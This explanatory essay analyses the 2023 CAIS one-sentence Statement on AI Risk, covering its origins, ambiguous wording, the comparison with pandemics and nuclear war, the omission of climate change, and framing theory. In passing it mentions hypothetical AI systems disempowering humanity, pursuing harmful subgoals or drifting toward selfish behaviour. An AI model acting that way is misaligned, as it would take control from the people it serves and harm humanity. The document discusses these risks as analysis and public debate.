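# The 2023 Statement on AI Risk and its comparison with pandemics and nuclear war

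## What is the Statement on AI Risk?

The Statement on AI Risk is a single sentence published on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco. It begins, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and the ten words that complete it are "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it by the day of release. They included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, along with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose work underlies modern AI. The list has since passed 700 names, according to CAIS's *Reducing societal-scale risks from AI*. People have argued ever since the statement's release about whether AI could kill everyone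 and whether it belongs alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

Dan Hendrycks founded the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) after finishing a doctorate in computer science at Berkeley, and in 2023 it had more than a dozen employees, according to Time's *Dan Hendrycks*. The *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (Center for AI Safety, 2023), issued with the statement, gave the organization's mission as "reducing societal-scale risk from AI through research, field-building, and advocacy". The statement uses the same unusual adjective, "societal-scale". Field-building means drawing more people into safety work through courses, fellowships and a computing cluster. *Doom, Inc* (Brownell, 2023) reported that one significant donor was Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Soon after the statement, Hendrycks became safety adviser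 to Elon Musk's company xAI, for a salary of one dollar and no equity.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) introduced the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* with a four-sentence, 78-word preamble on the page that lists the signatures. In it, CAIS acknowledged that experts, journalists, policymakers and the public already discuss "a broad spectrum of important and urgent risks from AI", but wrote that "it can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe ones. CAIS wanted the statement to remove that obstacle and create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures take those risks seriously.

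In its technical sense, common knowledge is what everyone knows, knows that others know, and so on. Suppose a hundred researchers each privately think AI might end humanity, and each expects the others to laugh at the idea. A survey could tell them that most of their colleagues share the worry, but each might still wonder whether a given colleague had read the survey and would admit to agreeing with it. A public list of names removes both doubts, because everyone on it can see the other names and knows that the others can see theirs. This makes the subject much easier to raise with colleagues.

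### The spring of 2023

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and by spring millions of people were using such programs. In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a stronger model whose abilities surprised even people who worked on AI safety. *AGI Safety*, a talk from the research group FAR.AI, describes a workshop that February, shortly before GPT-4 appeared, where some still hesitated to take artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most tasks) seriously. Later in March the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit concerned with AI, published the pause letter, which asked for a six-month halt to training the largest models.

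In May 2023, Hinton left Google so that, he said, he could speak more freely about the harms AI might do. The heads of leading AI companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, met President Biden and Vice President Harris to discuss regulation. On 16 May (Los Angeles Times, *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology*, 2023), Altman appeared before a Senate subcommittee and asked for government rules, saying, "If this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong". About a week before the statement came out, Altman and two OpenAI colleagues proposed an international body for AI safety modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was therefore using the nuclear comparison before it appeared in the statement.

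CAIS released the statement on the day of a US-EU Trade and Technology Council meeting in Sweden, where politicians and technology executives expected to discuss AI regulation. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the timing was deliberate. CAIS did not mention the meeting in its press release.

### How the text came about

David Krueger, a machine learning researcher who was then a professor at Cambridge, had the idea of using a single sentence instead of a longer letter, hoping to reach a broader consensus. He later told a Canadian parliamentary committee that he had "initiated" the statement. *AI Safety Newsletter #9*, which the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published a week after the statement, described the text as "written by" CAIS. The two accounts are consistent if Krueger proposed the format and CAIS wrote the words. Neither account says who chose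 pandemics and nuclear war.

Krueger had personal reasons for wanting extinction from AI discussed openly. He told the committee that for most of his time in the field it was "a taboo topic" and researchers feared for their careers if they raised it. In *Diary of a Doomer*, he describes telling his labmates over drinks, as a master's student in Montreal, that a superhuman AI would "eat the earth". They looked at him as if he were crazy. Some time later, after the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had brought the idea into the newspapers, Krueger started an argument on his research group's mailing list. It drew 66 replies, 21 of them from Krueger and 11 from Bengio, one of his supervisors, who at the time attributed the public alarm to people reading "too much science fiction".

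Hendrycks, who organized the statement, gave a similar account. He described the statement to Roose as a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had shared their worries only in private, and said that many more people in AI had those worries than outsiders supposed. Both men had a stake in this account, since the statement seems more important if it broke a deep silence. The account also doesn't fit Bengio, the second signatory, who a decade earlier was openly arguing the other side. Hinton had changed his mind too, having once thought that AI smarter than people was at least 30 to 50 years away. The list therefore included both people who had kept quiet and people who had recently changed their minds, and readers can't tell from a signature alone which group a person belongs to.

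The organizers first showed the text to a few prominent researchers, including Hinton. It then reached several of the large AI companies, where some employees signed it. CAIS checked each signature by email or through personal contact.

The Future of Life Institute also helped. In late May its president, the physicist Max Tegmark, emailed people including Ramón Brena, a retired AI researcher in Mexico who had signed the pause letter. The subject line was "Invitation to join Hinton, Bengio & Amodei". Tegmark wrote that it was essential to "mainstream and legitimize debate about AI's most severe risks", which is close to the preamble's purpose. Brena thought it over and declined. He told Brownell that, among other doubts, he found the comparison with pandemics manipulative so soon after COVID-19.

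*Statement on AI Extinction* announced the statement on release day on the forum of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to put money and careers where they will do the most good. The post described the aim in political terms, as a hope to bring the risk further into the "overton window", the range of opinions a person can hold in public and still seem respectable.

### Three kinds of risk

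That forum post uses "x-risk", short for existential risk, in place of the statement's word "extinction". Roose also referred to an "existential threat" at the start of his report. Writers on AI use these terms interchangeably, but the terms have different meanings.

Extinction risk is the chance that an event kills every human. Existential risk also includes the chance of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Global catastrophic risk is the chance of serious harm on a world scale, whether or not humanity survives.

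One scenario shows how extinction, existential catastrophe and global catastrophe differ. Interviewed by Mattila in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab*, Krueger described futures in which people are "not literally extinct" but have lost all power to AI systems. There might be far fewer people, or they might be confined to Earth while AI explores the rest of the universe, or they might live as pets and farm animals do now. This is not extinction, because people are still alive, but it is an existential catastrophe if it is permanent. If people instead won back control and rebuilt after a terrible century, that century would be a global catastrophe, but neither extinction nor an existential catastrophe.

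The first half of the statement refers to extinction, the narrowest of the three categories. Societal-scale risk, the category in the second half, is much looser. It covers any danger large enough to harm whole societies, and CAIS set no threshold for it.

### Frames and frame bridging

Sociologists who study social movements would call this kind of comparison a frame, a way of presenting an issue that conveys what kind of problem it is and why it matters. *Framing Processes and Social Movements* (Benford and Snow, 2000) traces the idea to the sociologist Erving Goffman, for whom frames let people "locate, perceive, identify, and label" what happens around them. Activists also use frames to simplify some part of the world in order to win supporters, reassure bystanders and discourage opponents.

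Benford and Snow divide framing into three tasks. In diagnostic framing, activists say what the problem is and who or what causes it. In prognostic framing, they say what people should do about it. In motivational framing, they give people a reason to act, moving them "from the balcony to the barricades", as the article puts it.

People who agree on a problem may still disagree about its cause. Benford's research on the nuclear disarmament movement of the 1980s found that the peace groups all feared nuclear war but disagreed bitterly about whether to blame moral decline, runaway technology, the defense industry, capitalism, or one or both of the superpowers. CAIS avoided that kind of dispute by leaving the cause out of its statement. DW observed on the day of its release that the signatories did not specify what the risks were, how to reduce them or who should do it, beyond calling the matter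 a global priority. In Benford and Snow's terms, the statement offers half a diagnosis and hardly any prognosis. Most of the motivation to act has to come from the names of the signatories and the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war.

Benford also found that disarmament activists who stressed how severe and urgent the nuclear threat was came to feel less able to do anything about it, and had to fall back on appeals to duty. A comparison with nuclear war may have the same effect on readers, though Benford's finding concerned committed activists and may not apply to someone who reads one sentence in a newspaper. Hendrycks offered some encouragement in the press release, where he said that the world had "successfully cooperated to mitigate risks related to nuclear war" and could do so again, but the 22-word statement itself includes none.

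Frame bridging is the term most relevant to the comparison. It comes from *Frame Alignment Processes, Micromobilization, and Movement Participation* (Snow, Rochford and colleagues, 1986), which used field research among two religious movements, the peace movement and several neighborhood groups to study how a movement's outlook comes to match that of the people it hopes to recruit. The paper calls this matching frame alignment and identifies four ways it happens. One is bridging, which links two or more compatible but previously unconnected frames so that concern about one can carry over to another. For example, a group that campaigns against pesticides in food might approach people who already care about farmworkers' health. It would need to show them only that the same chemicals are involved, without teaching them a new value.

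Hendrycks made this kind of comparison openly in the press release. He called for "the conversations that nuclear scientists were having" before the atomic bomb existed. He also said that "Pandemics were not on the public's radar before COVID-19", and argued that it was not too early to set up institutions for AI. The comparison encourages readers who already think governments should prevent nuclear war and prepare for pandemics to take the same view of AI.

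This is frame bridging, as sociologists define it, only if the frames are compatible and were unconnected beforehand. They are compatible if people's beliefs about preventing a pandemic or a nuclear war also make sense when applied to AI. If specialists had been listing AI with pandemics and nuclear war for years, the frames were already connected, and CAIS was publicizing an existing link.

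## What exactly does the sentence claim?

In the statement, CAIS says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and takes the existence of that risk for granted. On a plain reading, anyone who accepts the statement also accepts that AI carries some risk of extinction. But the security expert Bruce Schneier signed it and explained soon afterward, in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, that he didn't think AI posed such a risk.

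### "The risk of extinction from AI"

CAIS gave no figure for the risk and didn't need one, because mitigating a risk means reducing it, and even a small risk can be worth reducing. With about eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction amounts to eight million expected deaths (the number who would die, multiplied by the chance that it happens). Someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand can accept the statement, and so can someone who thinks extinction is more likely than not. They might disagree about almost everything else, including whether anyone should build advanced AI. CAIS gave no date either, so they might also disagree about whether the danger is five years away or a hundred.

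The philosopher Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard of fast.ai and Arvind Narayanan, who studies the effects of AI on society, objected to the words "from AI" on the day the statement was released. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), published by fast.ai, they called the phrase ambiguous but thought it implied "an autonomous rogue agent". They asked about people who use AI negligently, recklessly or maliciously, and argued that a "rogue human" with an AI's help is far more likely to do whatever harm a rogue AI might do, and to do it much sooner.

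The statement's wording covers people misusing AI as well as machines turning on their makers, just as "deaths from guns" covers murders as well as accidents. The complaint is fair about readers who picture only the second of these. Shortly before the statement came out, CAIS published a discussion of Bengio's views on how AI might threaten humanity. According to DW, the main route he described was a malicious person telling an AI to do something bad. He also worried about badly specified goals, harmful subgoals that an AI adopts on the way to a harmless goal, and a kind of evolutionary pressure toward selfish behavior. A person could accept the statement while believing in only one of these dangers.

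Misuse also makes it harder to separate AI from the dangers CAIS listed alongside it. If a terrorist used AI to design a virus that killed everyone, that would be both extinction from AI and a pandemic. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine about man-made threats to humanity, classified these dangers differently. Its editor, John Mecklin, said in 2020 that about 40 percent of its attention went to nuclear risk and 40 percent to climate, according to the *Columbia Journalism Review*. He treated "disruptive technologies", which included AI, as a sort of "threat multiplier" that made the other two dangers worse. CAIS counted AI as a danger in its own right, since it described pandemics and nuclear war as "other" risks.

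### "A global priority"

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) wrote "a global priority", not "the global priority", and didn't specify a budget, an agency, a rank or whose priority it should be. It also didn't rank extinction above the other harms of AI. In its newsletter a week later, CAIS described extinction as one risk among several, along with misinformation, bias, cyberattacks and weaponization.

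Lazar and colleagues gave the phrase a much stronger meaning, saying that global priorities should be "the most important, and urgent, problems that humanity faces". They allowed that recent progress might have raised the chance of a future AI wiping out humanity, but denied that this was urgent in the way that COVID-19 or the nuclear danger from Russia's war in Ukraine was. They argued that if existing AI systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the company heads who signed should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments. If the danger is further off and depends on some unpredictable scientific advance, as they thought most signatories believed, the harms AI already does should come first.

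The dilemma leaves out people who are unsure about the timing. Someone who sees a five percent chance that dangerous AI will arrive within ten years has a reason to begin work now, but might not think that chance justifies closing every data centre. Still, Lazar and colleagues were right that a reader can't tell from the statement how soon anyone expects the danger, and without knowing that, it is hard to say which other goals should come second to preventing it.

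The comparison doesn't settle how high a priority AI risk should be, because people disagree about how well the world handles pandemics and nuclear war. Some who welcomed the statement thought governments badly underfund work on both. If they are right, AI risk could get equal treatment and still receive very little funding.

Krueger used stronger language in a January 2026 essay on how societies can become more resilient. Krueger (2026) called for making preventing extinction an "overriding priority", arguing that all other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct. An overriding priority comes before everything else when money or attention runs short, so someone could consistently accept the 2023 wording and reject this one.

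### Three readings of "alongside"

Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, a study of American public opinion from August 2023, lists three ways to read the comparison. The comparison could mean that AI is as important a risk as pandemics and nuclear war (the equal-importance reading), that AI is roughly the same kind of danger (the same-kind reading), or only that AI should be among the risks the world works on (the shared-list reading). The researchers drew this distinction because many people who rejected the statement objected to treating AI as equal to nuclear war, and some of them might still have supported work on AI risk.

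The equal-importance reading needs a measure of importance, which could be how likely each danger is, how much harm it would do, or how much good extra effort would achieve. On any of these measures, someone who thinks AI scores far lower or far higher than pandemics has to reject this reading. The reading also implies that pandemics and nuclear war are about as important as each other, a claim that has nothing to do with AI. Judging whether the three risks are in fact of similar size takes evidence beyond the statement's wording.

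Whether AI risk is the same kind of risk as pandemics and nuclear war depends on how the kind is defined. CAIS's own category was "societal-scale" risk. Anyone who accepts that AI could cause human extinction would almost certainly place it in that category, since an event that kills everyone harms whole societies. The same-kind reading is harder to defend under a stricter definition. Pandemics and nuclear weapons have both killed people in large numbers in ways scientists understand, but extinction from AI has no precedent, and experts disagree about how it would happen. A reader who thinks pandemics and nuclear war are worth planning for because their mechanisms are known would put AI in a different class.

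The shared-list reading is the weakest. It is true if the risk is more than negligible, somebody could do something useful about it, and the same effort would not do more good elsewhere. Lazar and colleagues come close to accepting it. They wrote that the possible extreme risks of future AI should be part of the conversation, so long as they don't dominate it. Some of their disagreement with the statement is therefore about what "global priority" and "alongside" mean, although they would still rank present harms higher than most of the organizers would.

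The shared-list reading is so weak that it makes the statement nearly trivial. The Canadian education writer Stephen Downes thought that mitigating the risk of extinction "by anything" should be a global priority, and asked whether people had learned nothing from Oumuamua, the interstellar object that astronomers spotted passing through the solar system in 2017. If every possible cause of extinction belongs on the list, a person who accepts this reading agrees to little more than that AI is a possible cause.

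The two weaker readings fit ordinary English better. A mayor who calls road repair a priority alongside schools hasn't promised the two equal budgets. But the choice of comparison also matters, and comparing a risk to nuclear war suggests that it is grave. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), which organized the statement, put the words "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War" in the headline of its press release. In the same release, Hendrycks said that the dangers of future AI needed "the same level of effort" as the world had put into nuclear risk, which is very close to the equal-importance reading. The signatories signed the statement, not the press release, so the headline is good evidence of what CAIS meant but much weaker evidence of what they meant.

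### Extinction on one side only

CAIS used the word "extinction" only for AI. The statement doesn't specify how large a pandemic or nuclear war must be, so the terms can include an influenza pandemic that kills a million people or an exchange of a few warheads between two neighboring countries. A person can therefore accept the statement while believing that neither pandemics nor nuclear war could end humanity.

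This means that CAIS compared the worst case for AI with the whole range of cases for pandemics and nuclear war. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the chance of extinction from AI this century is one in a thousand and the chance of a nuclear war that kills 100 million people is one in ten. The expected deaths are then eight million from AI and ten million from nuclear war, which are close even though the war is a hundred times as likely. On these numbers, the equal-importance reading is roughly true for someone who counts expected deaths. It is false for someone who also counts all the people who would never be born after an extinction, because that person would think AI matters far more. It is also false for someone who thinks governments should deal with likely disasters before unlikely ones, because that person would put nuclear war first.

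Supporters of the statement disagreed about whether nuclear war belongs next to AI. One objection was that nuclear war would leave survivors who could rebuild, and a civilization that recovers has lost far less than one that ends. The reply was that many people don't give extinction a special status. They see it as eight billion deaths, which is terrible but can be weighed against other disasters, so they might reasonably worry more about a five percent chance of nuclear war than a one percent chance of an AI catastrophe. Both sides could accept the 22-word statement because CAIS didn't specify how much worse extinction is than a disaster with survivors.

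### Cause, blame and remedy

CAIS's diagnosis leaves out blame. The heads of some of the best-known AI companies signed the statement, but it names no company, government or user as being at fault. Lazar and colleagues argued that the greatest risks from technology have come from the people who control it and use it to gather power and wealth. Because they blamed people, they could also propose a remedy, which was to build institutions that reduce present harms and give more say to groups with few signatories.

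The statement's only hint of a remedy is the word "mitigating", which could mean technical research, licenses for developers, an international treaty or an outright ban. The comparison suggests a little more. Readers who think of nuclear war will think of arms control, in which a small number of governments accept limits and inspections. Readers who think of pandemics may think of early warning, stockpiles and vaccines, which are ways of coping with outbreaks that nobody managed to prevent. Arms control makes sense as a model for AI if a few companies or states can be held back. The pandemic approach depends on the world surviving the failures that get through, which it could not do if the failure were extinction.

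Signing the statement did not mean agreeing to the two remedies that CAIS backed in its newsletter a week later. Both came from an open letter by the AI Now Institute, a research group that concentrates on the present harms of AI. One would make developers legally liable for the harm their systems cause, and the other would let people override an AI's decisions. CAIS argued that measures like these would help against several risks at once, from biased decisions to AI agents that pursue the wrong goals.

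The comparison gives people a stronger or weaker reason to act depending on how they read "alongside". A reader who takes it to mean that the three dangers are equally important has a reason to want an effort as large as nuclear arms control. If it means only that all three belong on the list of global priorities, a few more research grants might be enough.

### Why not climate change?

The phrase "such as" leaves the list of societal-scale risks open, so it could include climate change. Climate scientists signed the statement, and CAIS mentioned them in its press release. Hendrycks defended the comparison with pandemics and nuclear weapons, but neither he nor Krueger seems to have said publicly why the statement doesn't name climate change.

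CAIS must have seen some similarity between AI and climate change. In its newsletter a week later, it introduced the competition between AI companies by describing climate change, traffic jams and overfishing as collective action problems, in which each party gains by carrying on but everyone ends up worse off.

Critics immediately noticed that the statement left out climate change. Lazar and colleagues argued that it was a better candidate for an urgent priority than AI because catastrophic climate change "has very likely already begun". Downes called climate change "notable in its absence" and treated it as an ongoing extinction risk. A critic in Vice added it to the comparison, objecting to putting AI risk "on the same level as climate change and pandemics".

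When the statement came out, supporters defended its omission of climate change in online discussions. One argued that AI risk resembles nuclear war and pandemics more than it resembles climate change. A fairly small number of actors control nuclear weapons or can engineer a pathogen, while nearly everyone burns fossil fuels, directly or indirectly, in daily life. Many AI disasters would also be abrupt, like a nuclear war or an outbreak, whereas the climate warms over decades. The argument works well for nuclear war and engineered pathogens, but not for natural pandemics, which need no actor, and "pandemics" in the statement covers both kinds. The supporter also conceded that AI was only "for now" a smaller part of daily life than energy use.

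Another defense was that climate change is unlikely to cause extinction. On this account, climate economists argue about losses of some percentage points of world output, which would be very bad but nowhere near the end of civilization. Others answered that the extreme cases are poorly understood, and that severe heat in India, for example, could worsen its conflict with Pakistan when both have nuclear weapons. But the defense fails whoever is right, because CAIS didn't require the other risks on its list to threaten extinction. They only had to be societal in scale, as climate change plainly is.

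The tactical argument is more convincing. Supporters feared that mentioning climate change would bring attacks from both political sides in the United States. People on the left might have thought it belittled climate change, and people on the right might have concluded that AI risk was just as political, or just as fake. An organizer who wanted as many signatures as possible had a good reason to avoid that. Others argued that leaving out the danger many readers worry about most was also a political signal. It looked like ignoring the obvious, and it could make concern about AI seem like a right-wing cause or a way of drawing attention from the climate. One supporter suggested naming nuclear war, climate change and pandemics together, as risks to "our species or our civilization".

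Someone also proposed the hole in the ozone layer as a comparison. Others rejected it because governments had solved that problem by regulating a few hundred factories that already had substitutes available, so the comparison would have made AI look like an easy problem. A comparison can suggest how difficult a problem is as well as how large.

Nobody in these discussions had tested whether adding climate change would have won or lost support. One participant pointed this out and said a cheap survey experiment could find out. Rethink Priorities found that people who rejected the statement often called climate change a more pressing problem, but this doesn't settle the question, because the same people might have objected just as strongly to seeing AI placed next to it.

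## Was it new to group AI with pandemics and nuclear war?

No, people who study threats to human survival had listed AI with nuclear war and disease for more than twenty years before the statement came out. Few people outside that small field had read their lists, so whether the statement counts as frame bridging depends on whether one means the frames of these specialists or those of the wider public.

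### The grouping before 2023

Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell warned in the 1950s that nuclear weapons could wipe out humanity. AI began to appear in similar warnings around 2000. In April 2000, Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published an essay in Wired called "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". He compared robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building machines molecule by molecule) with the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons of the twentieth century. Joy thought the new technologies could be worse, because they could copy themselves and a small group could misuse them without rare materials or large factories.

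Two years later, Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) treated such dangers as a single category. It listed eleven ways that intelligent life on Earth might suddenly go extinct, roughly in order of how likely he thought each was. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, nuclear war second, and the shutdown of a computer simulation that people might be living in third. A badly programmed superintelligence came fourth, just ahead of a genetically engineered virus. Natural disease was ninth and runaway global warming last. Bostrom offered the order as a tentative basis for discussion.

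His example of the AI danger was a machine that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. His example of the virus danger had already partly happened, when Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive for mice accidentally created a strain of mousepox that killed every unvaccinated mouse it infected and about half of the vaccinated ones.

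Bostrom grouped these dangers together because people can't learn to handle them by trial and error. Societies have become better at coping with wars, accidents and epidemics by living through them, but nobody would be left to learn from an extinction. He therefore excluded influenza, smallpox, the Black Death, Chernobyl and the two world wars, and wrote that even the worst of these were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". He also denied that a nuclear war between India and Pakistan would be an existential risk. CAIS's phrase "pandemics and nuclear war" covers smaller disasters of this kind. The 2002 list and the 2023 statement therefore name similar dangers but use very different criteria, and COVID-19 would meet only the statement's.

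A looser category was available by 2008, when Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković edited the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Specialists wrote most of the chapters, including Joseph Cirincione on nuclear war and the virologist Edwin Kilbourne on plagues. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work full time on the dangers of advanced AI, wrote the chapter on AI. Under the editors' rough threshold, a disaster that caused ten million deaths or ten trillion dollars of damage would count, and one that caused ten thousand deaths would not. This category is closer to what CAIS later called "societal-scale" risk, though CAIS gave no number.

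In 2012, the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge. They planned to study AI together with dangers from biotechnology, nuclear weapons and climate change. Price later wrote that the idea began in a shared taxi in Copenhagen, where Tallinn told him that in his pessimistic moments he thought he was more likely to die in an AI accident than from cancer or heart disease.

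Most people who heard a comparison of this kind before 2023 probably heard it from Elon Musk. In August 2014, after reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, he wrote on Twitter that AI was "Potentially more dangerous than nukes". This was a stronger claim than CAIS made, and it left out pandemics. Four months later, the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. Newspapers around the world reported both remarks.

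Meanwhile, grantmakers were grouping these risks in their funding. By 2016 Open Philanthropy, which later gave money to CAIS, had separate programs on pandemics and advanced AI, and it classed both as work on global catastrophic risks. It did much less on nuclear war, although it paid for research on nuclear winter. The Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn and Tegmark helped to found in 2014, worked on AI, biotechnology and nuclear weapons.

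Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, brought the grouping to a wider readership with *The Precipice*, published in March 2020 as COVID-19 was spreading. He judged AI the greatest existential risk of the coming century, ahead of engineered pandemics and far ahead of nuclear war. *AI Safety* (2024), a philosophical paper on whether safety measures could make matters worse, cites Ord and William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) for considering AI alongside nuclear and biological weapons.

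Some researchers treated AI as a cause of the other dangers instead of listing it alongside them. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), from work at the Existential Risk Observatory in Amsterdam, examines how existing kinds of AI could make disasters from known sources more likely. On this view, AI could be dangerous because it makes nuclear war more likely, even if no AI ever acts against its developers.

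### A survey that used nuclear war as the measure

Some AI researchers outside this field had already seen the nuclear comparison in a survey. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed people in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that produced ChatGPT, in May and June 2022. One question was whether it was "plausible" that an AI's decisions could lead, this century, to a catastrophe "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". Respondents could agree, weakly agree, weakly disagree or disagree, or say that the question made no sense or that they knew too little to answer. There was no neutral option.

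Of the 480 people who finished the survey, Michael and colleagues counted only the 327 who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years. They made up about 5 percent of all researchers who met that criterion. Among those who took a side, 36 percent agreed or weakly agreed. The figure was 46 percent among women and 53 percent among people who considered themselves part of an underrepresented minority. Michael and colleagues suggested that these groups might be more pessimistic because AI had already harmed them disproportionately.

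The sample was far from random. Americans made up 58 percent of respondents but about 35 percent of the field's professional association, and more than a third of respondents found the survey through Twitter. It isn't clear which way this biased the answer.

The wording probably had a larger effect. Several respondents complained that "all-out nuclear war" was far too strong and said they would have agreed with something milder, so 36 percent may understate how many were seriously worried. But "plausible" is a weak word, and someone who put the chance at one in a thousand might have agreed. Other respondents objected that an AI doesn't make decisions, since people choose its training data and where to use it. Michael and colleagues asked only whether the worst case for AI could be as bad as the worst case for nuclear weapons, which is one part of the equal-importance reading of the 2023 statement.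 They didn't mention extinction or pandemics.

The result became simpler as it spread. Stanford's *AI Index* reported it in April 2023, and Al Jazeera and other outlets picked it up within days, about six weeks before the statement. When *AI Safety* repeated the figure from the Stanford report, it described the respondents as "AI researchers", the danger as anything AI might cause, and the period as the next century rather than "this century".

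### Four ways to bring people's views into line

Snow and colleagues introduced the term frame bridging in a 1986 paper and defined it as linking "two or more ideologically congruent but structurally unconnected frames" about a particular issue. The beliefs in such frames fit together, but no organization or network joins the people who hold them. This is narrower than a comparison between any two problems. Bridging is one of four processes in the paper, and Benford and Snow define all four in their later review, which is also the source of the first two examples below.

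| Process | What a movement does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bridging | Links compatible frames that have no structural connection | West German campaigners against the World Bank joined their cause to those of peace, ecology and labor groups |
| Amplification | Clarifies or strengthens a belief that people already hold | Civil rights marchers adopt the slogan "We Shall Overcome" |
| Extension | Takes up other people's concerns as part of its own cause | A peace group starts campaigning against poverty to attract people who care about it |
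| Transformation | Changes what people take something to mean | Campaigners persuade the public that drunk driving is a crime and not bad luck |

The statement amplified a grouping that existential-risk researchers already knew. They had been reading lists that included AI, engineered disease and nuclear war since 2002, and by 2016 the same donors and institutes were working on more than one of the three. CAIS simplified the idea by dropping asteroids, nanotechnology and simulations, and strengthened it by attaching famous names.

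The 2023 statement was still new in some ways. Benford and Snow argue that a frame is usually new because of how activists combine its elements, which need not be original themselves. Bostrom had published his list as sole author in a small online journal, whereas CAIS published a much shorter one signed by the people who were building the technology.

The grouping was much less familiar to policymakers. A White House report of October 2016, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, described a future in which superintelligent machines leave humans extinct, but concluded that such long-term worries should have little effect on current policy. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* therefore slightly overstates the case when it says that documents from the US government in 2016 and the European Commission in 2021 never included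 societal collapse among the risks of AI.

Nobody seems to have measured how many newspaper readers knew of the grouping before May 2023. They had already had several chances to read that AI might be as dangerous as nuclear weapons, from Musk's remark to the reports on the 2022 survey. The addition of pandemics was probably new to most of them, as was the idea that all three belonged to one recognized class of danger that researchers and donors had been working on for years.

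Bridging requires compatible frames as well as unfamiliarity. Most readers of the statement accepted that governments should try to prevent mass death, but many didn't accept that AI could cause it. Even in the 2022 survey, nearly two thirds of the researchers who took a side rejected the idea that AI's decisions could plausibly lead to a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war.

A reader who thought of ChatGPT as a way of cheating on homework had to change their mind about what AI is to agree with the statement. The comparison does little to bring about this transformation. It shows readers who already believe in the danger how seriously to take it, but gives others no reason to believe in it, so that reason had to come from the names of the signatories.

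The statement is a poor example of extension. CAIS mentioned pandemics and nuclear war without offering to work on either, and the statement offered arms control campaigners nothing for their cause. CAIS's endorsement of the AI Now Institute's proposals a week later is a better example, because it took up the concerns of people who cared mainly about AI's present harms.

Benford and Snow report a hypothesis, drawn from a study of two West German campaigns, that a frame covering more problems can appeal to more groups, but only if people find the connection between the problems plausible. CAIS named three dangers but asked for action only on AI. The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war could make the risk from AI seem more serious, but CAIS had little reason to expect people campaigning on the other two to join it.

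### People who already agreed

Bridging can also mean reaching people who share a movement's concern but have no organization through which to act on it. Benford and Snow call such people an "unmobilized sentiment pool". The movement needs to find them and give them something to join, but it doesn't need to change their minds. In 1986, movements usually reached them by telephone and direct mail.

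The statement fits this meaning well. In the preamble, the Center for AI Safety described its audience as people who found it hard to voice a worry they already had. Krueger and Hendrycks both said that many AI researchers were in this position. The 2022 survey supports this independently. More than a third of the respondents who took a side thought a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war was plausible, at a time when, according to Krueger, the subject was still taboo. Most of these respondents probably did not belong to any group that campaigned about the subject.

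Michael and colleagues also asked respondents to predict how many of their peers would agree with each statement. They worried that a young researcher might avoid an important topic in the false belief that nobody else valued it, and they hoped that publishing the answers would correct such mistakes. CAIS was trying to solve the same problem by collecting signatures.

The fit is imperfect. Signing was a small act that didn't make the signatories members of anything or commit them to further work. Some of them, including Hinton and Bengio, had changed their minds recently and had not silently agreed for years. GPT-4 may have done more than any campaigner to persuade people like them.

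The label "frame bridging" therefore describes the list of names better than the comparison. When CAIS collected signatures, it connected scattered people who already held similar views, but specialists had linked AI with pandemics and nuclear war long before the statement did. For general readers the comparison was an attempt at bridging, but it could succeed only with those who already believed that AI might kill on a very large scale.

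### The securitization account

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and other scholars of international relations developed a different theory, called securitization, that covers claims like the one in the statement. A speaker securitizes an issue by presenting it as a threat to the survival of something valuable, usually a state, to justify exceptional measures. If the audience accepts the claim, the government may do things that ordinary politics would not allow, such as acting in secret or suspending normal rules. The theory is about whether people accept that a threat exists, so a successful securitization doesn't show that the danger is real. Buzan and Wæver use the term macrosecuritization when the threat is to humanity as a whole, or when the danger organizes many smaller security concerns around it.

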